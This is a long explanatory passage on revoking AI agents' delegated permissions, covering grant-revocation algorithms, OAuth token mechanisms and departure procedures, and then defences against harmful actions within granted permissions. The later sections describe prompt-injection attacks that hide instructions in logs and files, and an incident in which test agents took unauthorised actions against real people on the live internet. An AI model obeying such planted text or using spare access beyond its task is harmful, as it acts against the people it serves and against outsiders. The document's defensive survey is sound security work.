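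Revocation also differs from expiry, which needs no decision and no message. A token that expires at 11:05 stops working at 11:05 even if the network is down and Dana is asleep. Suspension blocks a permission but keeps the record of it. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) implements this with a negative authorization, a recorded denial that overrides any permission. The permission stays in the catalogue, marked as unusable, and works again once somebody withdraws the denial. If Dana only suspects the agent, suspension is the better first step, because if she is wrong she can withdraw the denial without having to rebuild the grants.

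Revoking an agent's authority does not undo what the agent has already done. If the release agent has put build 512 in staging, the build stays there until someone replaces it. Revocation can even prevent recovery, because if the release agent is the only party with permission to restore the previous version, ending all its permissions leaves nobody able to do so. A person or a fixed program should therefore hold the same permission.

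### A permission with two sources

Revocation becomes harder once people can pass permissions on. Griffiths and Wade (1976), in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, worked out the standard solution for System R, a database IBM was developing. Users could grant others rights over a table, with or without the right to grant them further. Users could revoke only the grants they had made themselves. Revoking a grant left the system as if that grant had never been made.

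Suppose the payments logs have an owner who gives access to Dana and to Omar, who handles customer complaints. Both pass it to the release agent, at different times:

```
t=10  owner          → Dana               may pass on
t=20  owner          → Omar               may pass on
t=30  Dana           → release agent      may pass on
t=40  release agent  → diagnostic agent
t=50  Omar           → release agent      may pass on
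```

At t=60 Dana revokes her grant to the release agent. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. It deletes the grant from t=30.
2. It looks for the release agent's earliest remaining source that allows passing on. This is Omar's grant, from t=50.
3. It revokes every grant the release agent made before t=50. The diagnostic agent therefore loses the access it received at t=40.
4. It repeats the procedure for anyone to whom the diagnostic agent passed the access.

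The release agent can still read the logs because of Omar's grant, but the diagnostic agent can't. Under the definition, the diagnostic agent loses access because, without Dana's grant, the release agent would have had no access to pass on at t=40. If Omar had made his grant at t=35, the diagnostic agent would have kept its access.

Keeping a grant whenever its maker has another source fails when grants form a loop. Suppose Omar made no grant, and the diagnostic agent had the right to pass access on and granted it back to the release agent at t=45. After Dana's revocation, each agent would still have the other as a source. With timestamps, the release agent's remaining source dates from t=45, too late to support the grant it made at t=40. That grant ends, and the one from t=45 ends with it. Griffiths and Wade had collusion between users in mind, but agents that share permissions to get a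 job done could create such a loop unintentionally.

The original mechanism had a flaw, which Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. When someone made the same grant twice, System R kept only the earlier time. In the first graph, if the release agent repeats its grant to the diagnostic agent at t=55, the system ignores the repetition. When Dana revokes her grant, the system finds only the grant from t=40 and removes it. The diagnostic agent loses access it should have kept, because the release agent had Omar's permission by t=55 and the repeated grant was valid. Fagin's version records every grant separately, and he proved that it gives the right result. A company that deletes duplicate grants from its records reintroduces the flaw.

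Even the corrected rule may surprise Dana, because whether the diagnostic agent keeps its access depends on when Omar acted, and she can't see his grants. Griffiths and Wade therefore let users label grants. If Dana labels her grant L1 and the release agent gives its hand-over the same label, revoking her grant also ends the hand-over, whatever Omar has done. With agents, the service that records grants should attach the label, because an agent could leave it off by mistake or because it was misled. The link from grant G-42.1 to its parent G-42 works like this label.

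Sometimes an organisation needs to revoke a permission without ending the grants that depend on it. Bertino and colleagues point out that when someone is promoted, a recursive revocation deletes everything that person ever granted and everything that followed from it, and others must then reissue it all. They add a noncascading revocation, which removes only the one permission. The surviving grants still need a source of authority, so a system can record them as the revoker's own.

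### Three choices when Dana leaves

Åsa Hagström and colleagues brought these variants together in 2001. They classified revocations along three dimensions with two options each, which gives eight schemes. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, define the dimensions in a form that is easy to apply to Dana, who leaves the company on Friday 12 March while the release agent is running:

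| Dimension | Narrower option | Wider option |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation: what happens to rights she passed on | Local: Dana loses her rights, and the release agent keeps what she gave it | Global: the agents lose whatever came to them through Dana |
| Dominance: what happens to the same rights from other people | Weak: Dana keeps log access that Omar gave her | Strong: she loses that too, if Omar's authority depends on the revoker |
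| Resilience: how long the effect lasts | Delete: a colleague can grant her access again | Negative: a recorded denial blocks new grants until somebody removes it |

The company should choose a strong, negative revocation for Dana herself. She should have no access from any source after her employment ends, and the denial also stops an outdated script from restoring her account on Monday.

Choosing how far a revocation should propagate is harder. For an ordinary departure, it is better to revoke globally, which also deletes the grants the person made, and have a successor make new grants beforehand for the work that should continue. Cramer and Casini would delete a person's grants after an abuse of rights but keep them after a change of job, which an ordinary departure resembles. However, the release agent acts on Dana's behalf. If her grants stayed in place under local revocation, the agent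 would keep deploying on the authority of someone who can no longer answer for it, and the log would still name her.

The timing of the successor's grants matters because of the timestamp rule. If she makes them on Thursday, any hand-over the release agent made before then still depends on Dana's grant and ends with it on Friday. The release agent would have to make that hand-over again.

If Dana leaves because she misused her rights, the company should also review what she set up. Other people may have granted permissions in good faith to an agent she created, and even a strong global revocation of Dana's rights doesn't remove those permissions.

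Cramer and Casini found several faults in the eight schemes, one of which concerns timing. Suppose the owner of the logs gives access directly to both the release agent and the diagnostic agent, then performs a strong global deletion on the release agent. If the release agent had already passed its own access to the diagnostic agent, the diagnostic agent loses even the access it got from the owner. If the release agent had not yet done so, the diagnostic agent loses nothing. A difference of one second can therefore change the result, and agents can make many grants in that time.

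Deleting permissions also makes wrongful revocations hard to undo. Suppose the company lets a monitoring agent perform strong revocations, and hostile text causes it to delete the permissions of twenty healthy agents. When the company later takes away the monitor's power to revoke, the deletions remain, because there is no record of the old permissions. Cramer and Casini would instead use denials, which lose their effect when their issuer loses the right to issue them. Taking away the monitor's power would then repair the damage in one step, but it would also reactivate any agent that the monitor had stopped for a good reason, so somebody should review the denials first.

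They also consider a weak negative revocation contradictory, since a weak revocation leaves other people's grants alone, while a negative one is a lasting denial that has to override them. They drop that combination and split dominance into three levels, which leaves ten schemes. A company needs only one scheme for departures, one for suspected abuse and one for temporary halts, and it should decide in advance which to use for each.

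### How the services find out

System R checked permissions against its own tables, so a change took effect soon afterwards. A modern log server may accept a signed token without consulting another system. Five different mechanisms help it detect when the authority behind the token has ended.

Short token lifetimes are the simplest method. The authorization server issues a token that lasts five minutes, and the agent requests a new one before it expires. The server checks the grant at each request. After Dana revokes the grant, the server refuses the next request, and the last token expires within five minutes. The coalition recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes for delegation tokens. The method fails if the server renews tokens automatically without checking the grant. Many OAuth clients hold a refresh token, a longer-lived token used only to obtain new access tokens, and the OpenID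 Foundation group warns that an agent may still hold active refresh tokens after completing its task.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the revocation endpoint, an address at the authorization server for cancelling tokens. The client sends the token there and proves its identity. The server confirms that it issued the token to this client, then invalidates it and, where applicable, other tokens from the same authorization. The standard is designed for a cooperative client that no longer needs its token. Dana can't rely on a misbehaving agent to submit its own token, so an administrator needs another way to cancel tokens at the server. The cancellation also has no effect at a log server that checks only signatures and expiry times.

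Introspection closes that gap by having the log server check the token with the authorization server. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, ed., 2015), the log server sends the token it has received to the authorization server, which replies with whether the token is active and may include details such as its scope and user. After a revocation, the reply is that the token is inactive. The log server can store replies to save time, but a revocation then takes effect only when the stored reply expires.

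A status list lets a service check whether a token has been revoked by downloading the statuses of many tokens at once. The issuer gives each token a position in the list and publishes the list at a fixed address. The log server fetches a signed copy and reads the status at the token's position. With one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125 kilobytes before compression. With two bits, the issuer can also mark a token as suspended. The issuer doesn't learn which tokens a service is checking, which is useful when the service belongs to another company. The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how old a copy the service will accept.

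With shared signals, the issuer contacts the services. The OpenID Foundation publishes a Shared Signals Framework for exchanging security events, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked". The log server subscribes to events from the company's identity provider. When Dana's session ends, the provider sends a signed message that identifies her. The log server verifies the signature, looks for matching sessions and tokens, and stops accepting them. If the message reports only that Dana's session has ended, the log server must still determine that the diagnostic agent's token depends on her, so the company needs a convention for including the grant's number.

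| Mechanism | Longest delay after revocation | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short lifetime | The time left on the token | Renewal without checking the grant |
| Revocation endpoint | None at the authorization server; until expiry at services that don't ask it | Services that verify tokens on their own |
| Introspection | The time a service stores replies | The authorization server goes down |
| Status list | The age of the service's copy | Services keep using an old copy |
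| Shared signals | The time to deliver and process a message | A message gets lost, or a service never subscribed |

A company can use revocation signals and also give each grant of authority a short lifetime. Signals allow a fast response when they arrive, and the short lifetime limits the damage if one is lost.

### Why derived tokens survive

On 10 March, the release agent exchanged its log token for a narrower one that the diagnostic agent could use. The new token has its own serial number, expiry time and signature, so if the authorization server cancels the release agent's token at 14:20, the log server will still accept the diagnostic agent's token. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A request to the RFC 7009 revocation endpoint may cancel both tokens, depending on whether the server treats them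 as products of the same authorization.

The company can add the missing link by having the authorization server record which token each new token came from and never let the new one outlast its source. When someone cancels a token, the server cancels everything derived from it and notifies the services that accept those tokens. The coalition expects revocation to cascade in this way, through either a central service or events. But if the diagnostic agent used its token to get a third one from the ticket company's server, Dana's company can only notify the ticket company, which may not act. The reliable limit on that token is a short lifetime, which the two companies have to agree on in advance.

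Tokens that contain their own history don't have this problem. Every macaroon derived from `grant-42` still begins with that identifier, so the log server can stop all of them, including copies it has no record of, by refusing the identifier. Stopping only one branch requires a caveat that identifies the branch. Storj, a cloud storage company, bases access on a hierarchy of keys. Its *Access Revocation* explains that an application can put a time limit on each grant but must still be able to revoke access, and that deleting the primary grant is one of two ways to do so.

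### How many calls get through

If no revocation message reaches the services, an agent can keep using its token until it expires. It can make at most its call rate multiplied by the time left. At two calls a second, a token with 60 minutes left allows 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 calls after revocation, and one with 5 minutes left allows 600. If Dana revokes at a random moment in the token's life, the average is half the maximum for its full lifetime. A hundred copies of the agent, each with its own token, could make 720,000 calls in 60 minutes or 60,000 in 5 minutes.

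Members of the OpenID Foundation group have seen agents use tokens that last four months. At two calls per second, an agent could make more than 20 million calls with a token that has 120 days left.

Asking the authorization server about every call removes nearly all of this exposure but costs far more queries. For one agent working around the clock at two calls a second:

| Method | Most calls after revocation | Queries to the authorization server per day |
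|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 7,200 | 24 |
| 5-minute tokens | 600 | 288 |
| Introspection, replies stored for 30 seconds | 60 | 2,880 |
| Introspection on every call | Those already past the check | 172,800 |

A hundred such agents would send the server 200 queries a second under the last method. Each query also delays a call. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, a task with 500 calls in a row takes 10 seconds longer, which few people would notice.

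Outages are the greater worry. A server that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 45 minutes in a 31-day month. If services refuse calls while they can't check them, every agent stops for those 45 minutes. If they let calls through, revocation stops working until the server is back. If agents use five-minute tokens and renew them two minutes before they expire, an outage shorter than two minutes doesn't interrupt them. For highly capable agents, the coalition requires gateways to refuse calls when a check fails and have a planned fallback, such as halting the agent or sending its requests to a person.

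The number of calls is also a crude measure of harm. The agent may use 600 calls to read 600 log entries, but it can put a bad version into production with one. Production deployments are rare, so the company can check each one with the authorization server while letting the agent read logs with an ordinary five-minute token. If the deployment service must also claim an approved ticket for each release, an agent with no ticket can make 600 attempts and deploy nothing.

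The calculation counts only calls made after Dana revokes, but the agent may have been misbehaving before that. If nobody notices for half an hour, it will have made 3,600 calls. Cutting token lifetimes from five minutes to one prevents at most 480 calls, while noticing ten minutes sooner prevents 1,200. Once token lifetimes are reasonably short, money spent on monitoring probably does more good than shortening them further.

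### Stored decisions and sub-agents

Griffiths and Wade faced the same trade-off between the overhead of checking permissions and the delay in revocation. Access to tables was frequent and revocation was rare, so they had System R check a user's permission once per transaction and store the result. A revocation made during a transaction took effect only when the transaction ended. That delay is harmless when a query takes a second, but a modern data stream can stay open much longer. If the diagnostic agent opens a live stream of log entries at 14:10 and the log server checks the token only when the stream opens, entries keep flowing after the token has expired. The server has to close the stream when the token expires or a revocation message arrives.

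Agents that start other agents cause a different problem. Suppose the release agent has started five sub-agents, each with its own certificate and token. Stopping the release agent's process leaves them running, so the company needs a record of which agent started which. It should first end the right to delegate and the right to start agents, because otherwise the release agent may start a sixth while the company is cancelling the five. It should then cancel tokens from the top of the tree downwards. It should also cancel any jobs the agent scheduled for later, which would otherwise still run.

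The coalition acknowledges that when a sub-agent belongs to another organisation, a company depends on that organisation to carry out the revocation. The company can at least limit the scope and lifetime of the authority it delegates to the sub-agent.

### Data the agent has already read

Revoking access to a file doesn't remove what the agent learned from it. Griffiths and Wade excluded this problem and did not try to stop authorized users from copying data into tables that others could read. They handled views, which are saved queries that fetch current data from a table each time somebody uses them. When a view's creator lost all rights to the underlying table, the system deleted the view and every grant of it, but it left copies of the data in place.

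The same distinction applies to an agent's stored material. A search tool that queries the logs each time stops working when the agent loses access to them, but notes, summaries and indexes that the agent built from the logs remain. A running instance may also have log entries in its context, the text its model receives with each request, and can still quote them after it loses access. The company has to end that instance and delete or restrict the notes, because a new instance started with the old notes would have the data again. If the agent has sent entries to an outside supplier, the company's only recourse is its contract with that supplier.

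### Stopping a half-finished deployment

A database can abandon a transaction and restore the earlier state, but a deployment in progress is harder to undo. Suppose the payments service runs on eight servers, and the deployment service updates them one at a time, taking five minutes for each. Dana revokes the agent's permission after 17 minutes, when three servers have the new version and the fourth is partway through its update.

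Under the System R rule, the deployment would run for another 23 minutes. That may be acceptable if Dana is leaving on good terms, but not if the agent is installing build 512. Stopping the deployment immediately would leave the fourth server broken. The deployment service could instead check the grant between servers. It would finish the fourth server at 20 minutes, find the grant revoked and stop, leaving four servers on each version.

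Someone must then finish or reverse the job, but the agent no longer has the authority to do either. The deployment service could reverse it under its own permission, following a procedure engineers wrote in advance. For some releases the procedure should require a person's decision, because the new version may have changed the payments database format so that the old version can't read it.

The coalition permits grace periods for operations under way, but favours fast revocation for high-risk delegations. The reason for the revocation seems a better guide to whether work should be allowed to finish than the risk of the delegation alone. A production deployment is always high-risk, but when Dana is only changing jobs, letting an approved release finish is safer than interrupting it. The revocation message should therefore include a reason, or at least whether work in progress may continue.

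### Dana's last day

Disabling Dana's staff account on 12 March does not necessarily stop the release agent. The agent has its own certificate, and it may hold a refresh token that works without her logging in. The departure process for staff has to cover the agents that depend on them, in an order that leaves no gap:

1. On Thursday, the company searches its register and grant records for entries that list Dana as grantor, principal or owner.
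2. Her successor makes new grants for the work that should continue. Nobody copies the old ones automatically, because some of them may no longer serve a purpose.
3. On Friday at 15:00, an administrator suspends the release agent's rights to start deployments, delegate and start other agents.
4. The deployment in progress finishes or stops between servers.
5. The company revokes Dana's grants, records a denial against new ones, cancels the refresh and access tokens that depend on her, and notifies the services.
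6. A new instance of the release agent starts under the successor's grant.
7. Someone presents one of the old tokens to each service and confirms that the service refuses it.

If the company is also retiring the agent, the coalition adds that it must securely erase the agent's private keys, deal with any sensitive data the agent holds and revoke the rights the agent passed on. The company should keep the log entries and the retired register entry, because an investigator may need to know in June what the agent was allowed to do in March.

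The company must also decide who may stop an agent. Only Dana and people above her should be able to make her grants, but more people should be able to stop an agent, since she may be on a plane when something goes wrong. The engineer on call could be allowed to suspend any release agent for an hour, while only the principal, the owner and the security team could revoke its authority permanently. A wrongful suspension usually does little harm, but an attacker who could suspend agents at will could block an urgent security fix, so each suspension must record who made it and end automatically. The agent itself should not be allowed to lift a suspension, renew its own grant or register a replacement for itself.

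There is little evidence about how well organisations end authority they have granted. The OpenID Foundation group's report of four-month tokens comes from its members' experience. One passage mentions production deployments and another a single system, and the group doesn't say how many organisations it looked at. The report shows that the practice exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. Neither the group nor the coalition reports how long a revocation takes to reach every service in a working system.

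A company can measure how long revocation takes with a simple test. It gives a test agent a harmless permission at each service, has the agent call every service twice a second, and revokes the grant without warning the people who run the services. The time from revocation to the last successful call shows the delay at each service. The test should include a sub-agent, an open log stream and a token from another company's server, because revocation is most likely to fail in these cases.

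## Harmful actions within the permissions granted

Dana can revoke the release agent's authority only after she notices a problem. When the agent deployed build 512 to staging, no check failed. It is tempting to think that an agent with correct permissions is safe to deploy, but that conclusion needs three premises:

1. Every consequential action passes an enforcement point.
2. The company can list the actions an agent needs before the agent starts work.
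3. An action on the list is acceptable, whatever prompted the agent to take it.

If all three premises were true, the agent could do only what is on the list, and nothing on the list would do harm. Build 512 is a counterexample to the last one, because the same deployment would have been fine if Dana had asked for it.

### Instructions hidden in data

The sentence that caused the deployment is an example of prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can't reliably distinguish text it should follow, such as Dana's request, from text it should only examine, such as the log the agent has just opened. Anyone who can write to something the agent will read can therefore try to give it instructions. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the instructions arrive through a document, a web page or a tool's output. The attacker doesn't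 need an account at Dana's company, because a customer may be able to get a sentence into the payments log by typing it into the reference field of a payment.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in files, file names, settings and program output, aimed at agents that operate a computer through typed commands. Across 19 models and 40 tasks, the attacks succeeded in an average of 19.6 percent of runs, from 3.2 percent for the most resistant model to 41.9 percent for the least. The tests didn't include the newest models, so these rates may overstate the present risk.

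Training a model to ignore instructions in data makes attacks less likely to succeed. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a model that its developers had trained this way, and attacks succeeded in 7.8 percent of runs, compared with 29.6 percent for the model it was based on. But an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 7.8 percent chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would succeed at least once about 80 percent of the time (1 − 0.922²⁰).

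A permission check can't stop an attack that uses only actions the agent is allowed to take. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports this problem with workplace messaging. The harmless task and the attack had the same structure, so blocking the attack also blocked useful work. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need the agent to take any extra action. If a company asks an agent to choose a supplier, an attacker can plant a sentence that steers it towards one of several valid candidates, and the resulting order is still one the company authorized.

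### Permitted reads that add up

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions, with no attacker involved. Suppose the diagnostic agent is allowed to read the payments logs, where customers appear only as numbers, and the support tickets, where they give their names. A customer writes that her payment to a clinic failed at 12:41. If the log shows only one failed payment in that minute, the agent can connect her name to her number, and then to every other payment she made that week. If it puts all this in a fault report, it makes a disclosure that nobody authorized, even though the company approved both reads and the report.

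If five payments failed in that minute, the ticket alone could match any of them. A second complaint from the same customer would probably identify her, because few other customers would have had payments fail at both times. A rule that checks each read separately can't prevent this, because the disclosure depends on what the agent has already read.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and allows it to send only the totals to an outside auditor. An attacker plants a note that leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains data the user said must not be sent out.

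They propose tracking where each file came from. When an agent writes a file, a monitor outside the agent records every input as an ancestor of the new file, including any the agent copied nothing from. Before a file leaves, the monitor compares the file's ancestry with the user's restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". Ancestry alone doesn't distinguish a copy of the raw rows from a file of totals, since both descend from those rows, so the monitor also has to consider what the agent did to the rows, such as adding them up.

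Two small models carried out the forbidden action in 52 and 58 of 120 runs with planted instructions. When the monitor blocked violations and unknowns, those counts fell to 6 and 7, and each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. In a separate test, the monitor detected 86 percent of the violations that depended on earlier steps. This fell to 60 percent when Hossain and colleagues removed the links between files.

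Part of the premise about permitted actions still holds, because the monitor turns one aspect of an action's history into an attribute that a policy can test. An NGAC obligation can do much the same after an agent has read customer records. But the monitor works only if the agent's actions are visible to it. When Hossain and colleagues hid some events from it, it detected 64 percent of these violations, and blocking every unknown reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 77 percent.

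### More reach than the task needs

The request that an enforcement point checks may not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. If the release agent may both edit and run the payments service's tests, its permission to run them lets it run any program on the test machine. *LEANGUARD* (2026), another system that checks tool calls, stops calls whose effects it can't model, such as general shell commands, rather than letting them through unexamined. Such calls made up 13 percent of those it stopped on one benchmark.

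The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar problem with internet access. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models attempted a security exercise on a simulated network. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI has found no resulting harm. None of the agents broke out of their isolated environment.

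The agents did not need to break out, because AISI had given them internet access that allowed much more than its intended purpose, and nothing checked each action against that purpose. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which an agent defeats the controls around it.

The runs show that agents can use spare access in this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary work, because the conditions were unusual and 17 of the 19 actions came from one model. AISI had switched off the suppliers' filters against misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within its scope. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional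 scenario.

It is fair to call these permissions incorrect, because AISI could have limited the agents to the downloads they needed. A list of approved sites might not have been enough, because a site that supplies software may also accept messages and contributions. The check would have to separate reading from writing. AISI had judged open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Whether a permission is too broad depends partly on what the agent can do with it, which is another reason for the release agent's role to lapse when the company replaces the agent's model.

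### What the request leaves open

To limit an agent to what its task needs, somebody has to know what that is. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much the user specifies. In the release example, the three types might be:

| Request | What Dana specifies | What the agent takes from text it reads |
|---|---|---|
| "Deploy payments 2.4.1 to staging" | Action and details | Nothing |
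| "Deploy the version in ticket CHG-118 to staging" | Action | The version |
| "Do what the fault report recommends" | Neither | Action and details |

A policy for the first request can permit exactly one call. For the second, it can limit the agent to deploying payments to staging, and a trusted program can look up the version. For the third, a narrow policy blocks the work, while a broad one permits whatever the fault report's author wants. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often on requests of this kind. They also note that people typically leave details to the agent, which is much of the reason for using one.

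Researchers have tried to get around this either by writing a policy for each task and revising it as the agent learns more, or by finalising the plan before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write a policy from the user's request. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use. A conventional program checks every call and refuses any that no rule permits. After a tool returns a result, the model may propose a new policy. Their example is a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

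| What the agent has just learned | Proposed policy | How the system treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Search for that one email | Starting policy |
| The list asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service | Also read recent emails, look up the user's Slack name and send Slack messages | Expansion: needs approval |
| The user's Slack name is `alice` | Send Slack messages only to `alice` | Narrowing: applies automatically |
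| A planted email asks the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider | Also send email, if the model falls for it | Expansion: needs approval |

If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* applies automatically only when *A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*. This is tested with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. A policy that allows even one new call counts as an expansion and needs approval, even if it also removes a hundred old calls. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, which is the attenuation rule applied over time.

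Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent there, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many tasks as before on both. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. The AgentDojo figures exclude two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Shi and colleagues consider such attacks outside Progent's scope.

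The solver contributed less to these results than it might seem, because in the main tests the system automatically approved every expansion, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0 percent attack success rate therefore reflects how rarely the planted text misled the policy-writing model. The starting policy alone, left unchanged, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from a policy written before the agent had read anything hostile. This supports the premise that needed actions can be listed beforehand, at least for tasks with clearly stated goals, like many of those in AgentDojo.

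### CaMeL: a plan that hostile text cannot change

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. A model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program step by step. Material from outside goes to a separate, quarantined model. For "summarise today's fault report and send it to Ben", the program would be roughly:

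```
report  = find_report(today)
summary = quarantined_model("summarise", report)
send(summary, to = "ben@corp.example")
```

If the report contains "deploy build 512", the quarantined model may repeat it in its summary, but nothing is deployed because the program has no deployment step. The report also can't change the recipient, which comes from the user's request. An attacker could supply the address if the program took it from the report, so CaMeL also checks where each value came from before a tool uses it. A policy might require that a recipient's address come from the user or the staff directory.

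*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) considers this well suited to companies that can't retrain the models they use, but criticises the choice of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow. CaMeL also requires more work from developers than Progent does, because it replaces the agent's normal way of working, while Progent goes between an existing agent and its tools.

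Shi and colleagues, whose design competes with CaMeL, also object that CaMeL makes agents worse at completing their tasks. A plan that can't change poorly suits a task such as Alice's to-do list, where the agent learns what to do only by reading the email.

### Later tests

Ma and colleagues suspected that many defences do well only because benchmarks use fixed attacks, so they tested ten defences against attacks that adapt to the target. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let 28 percent of the adaptive ones succeed. Five defences had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on one model, but only Progent also resisted the adaptive ones. Progent's result is good independent evidence for per-task policies, although most of the defences they tested were either insecure or reduced the number of tasks completed.

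Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, tested DRIFT, another defence in which a model writes the policy, on AgentDojo. DRIFT reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.5 to 2.4 percent, but it also reduced the share of harmless tasks completed from 70.1 to 59.8 percent. Their own system did slightly better on both measures, at 0.6 and 60.8 percent. Since they were testing a competitor, somebody else should repeat the comparison.

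Nguyen and colleagues got a much less favourable result for Progent with agents that type commands. They adapted Progent and built a simplified version of CaMeL, then tested both with five models. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, attacks succeeded in 46.5 percent of runs without a defence and 43.0 percent with either one. The share of tasks completed fell from 54.0 percent to 17.0 percent under the Progent version and to 31.5 percent under the CaMeL version. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, successful attacks rose from 6.5 to 27.1 percent under the Progent version.

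They limit these conclusions to their own adaptations, which they tested on attacks and tasks chosen for difficulty, but there is a plausible reason for the difference. An AgentDojo tool has a name and separate arguments, so a rule can permit `send_slack_msg` with `to = alice`. A shell command is a line of text that may start several programs, so it lacks the distinct actions that a policy needs to refer to. Dana's company would do better to give the release agent a `deploy` tool with named arguments than a command line with a sophisticated filter.

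*ActPlane* (2026) takes another approach and enforces the policy in the operating system, where programs open files and make network connections. With a separate policy for each task, it reduced the number of unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28.

### When a model writes the policy

A company can't employ somebody to write a policy every time Dana makes a request, so all these designs depend to some extent on a language model. The program that enforces the policy gives the same answer every time, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that a consistent answer can still be wrong. For example, if the policy leaves out a necessary exception, enforcing it strictly will not correct the omission.

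A model may write a bad policy because it misunderstands the task or because an attacker misleads it. *Sapien* (2026) prevents attackers from misleading the model by showing it only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so an attacker who controls emails or logs cannot influence the policy. *Sapien* criticises Progent for passing tool results back to a model to revise the rules. Progent's solver limits the danger, because a misled model can request more permissions but not grant them. However, someone must then approve or refuse each request, and both useful and malicious requests arise from text the agent has read.

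Isolating the policy writer doesn't stop it from misunderstanding the task. ActPlane's policy writer also saw only the task description, and for 58 of 361 tasks it produced no real policy because the description didn't mention a file, command or other target that the system could restrict. *Environment Steering* (2026) acknowledges that its model-written policies may be too strict, too permissive, irrelevant or missing, and its developers checked them by hand. Manual checking is practical for a benchmark, but not for hundreds of requests a day.

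The model's mistakes matter less if it can only remove permissions. Progent lets an organisation write fixed rules that take priority over the task policy, so nothing a model writes can permit a call that those rules forbid. Dana's company could write the limits in her grant by hand and let a model tighten them for each task. If the model's policy is too loose, the agent still can't deploy the ledger service or release without a ticket, and if it is too strict, the task stalls and somebody notices.

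### Approval as part of the permission

When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the usual solution is to ask a person. That person's decision is binding only if the agent cannot take the action without their approval, and the approval covers only what they saw. If Ben approves "send the report" and the agent can change the recipient afterwards, the report could go to someone he didn't approve.

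Ma and Schmid's design ties a decision to an exact request:

1. The agent proposes an action and its arguments.
2. A trusted gateway adds the caller, the session and other facts the agent can't alter, and writes all the fields in a fixed order.
3. The gateway computes a code from the whole request with a secret key, *h* = HMAC(*K*, request). The approval refers to *h*.
4. The executor, the only component able to carry out the action, computes *h* again from the request it has received. It also checks that the approval is recent and that nobody has used it before.

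Changing one character of the recipient's address changes *h*, and the executor refuses the request. The approval expires because the facts Ben relied on may change. The single-use limit works like the claim on a change ticket, but it causes a problem when a reply is lost and the agent retries. Vivek Vuppala's worked example, published in Biometric Update, handles this by returning the original result when the same caller repeats an identical request, without acting twice. He also wants proof that a person gave the approval, which for risky requests means something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

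### How well people approve

Binding ensures that the system carries out what Ben approved, but he may still approve the wrong thing. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests were harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| The prompt shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
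|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The ordinary short prompt stopped fewer than half the harmful requests. Including more information in the prompt helped a great deal. Arranging that information better reduced approvals by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this benefit is uncertain because the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The two prompts with more information did equally badly on violations that ran through several intermediate steps, with 7 of 30 approved under each.

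Real work contains far fewer harmful requests. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and people approve at the rates for the best prompt. Over a thousand requests, they would spend roughly nine hours reading, refuse about 142 harmless requests, and have a 76 percent chance of stopping the harmful one. In practice they would probably read less carefully and approve more requests, both harmless and harmful.

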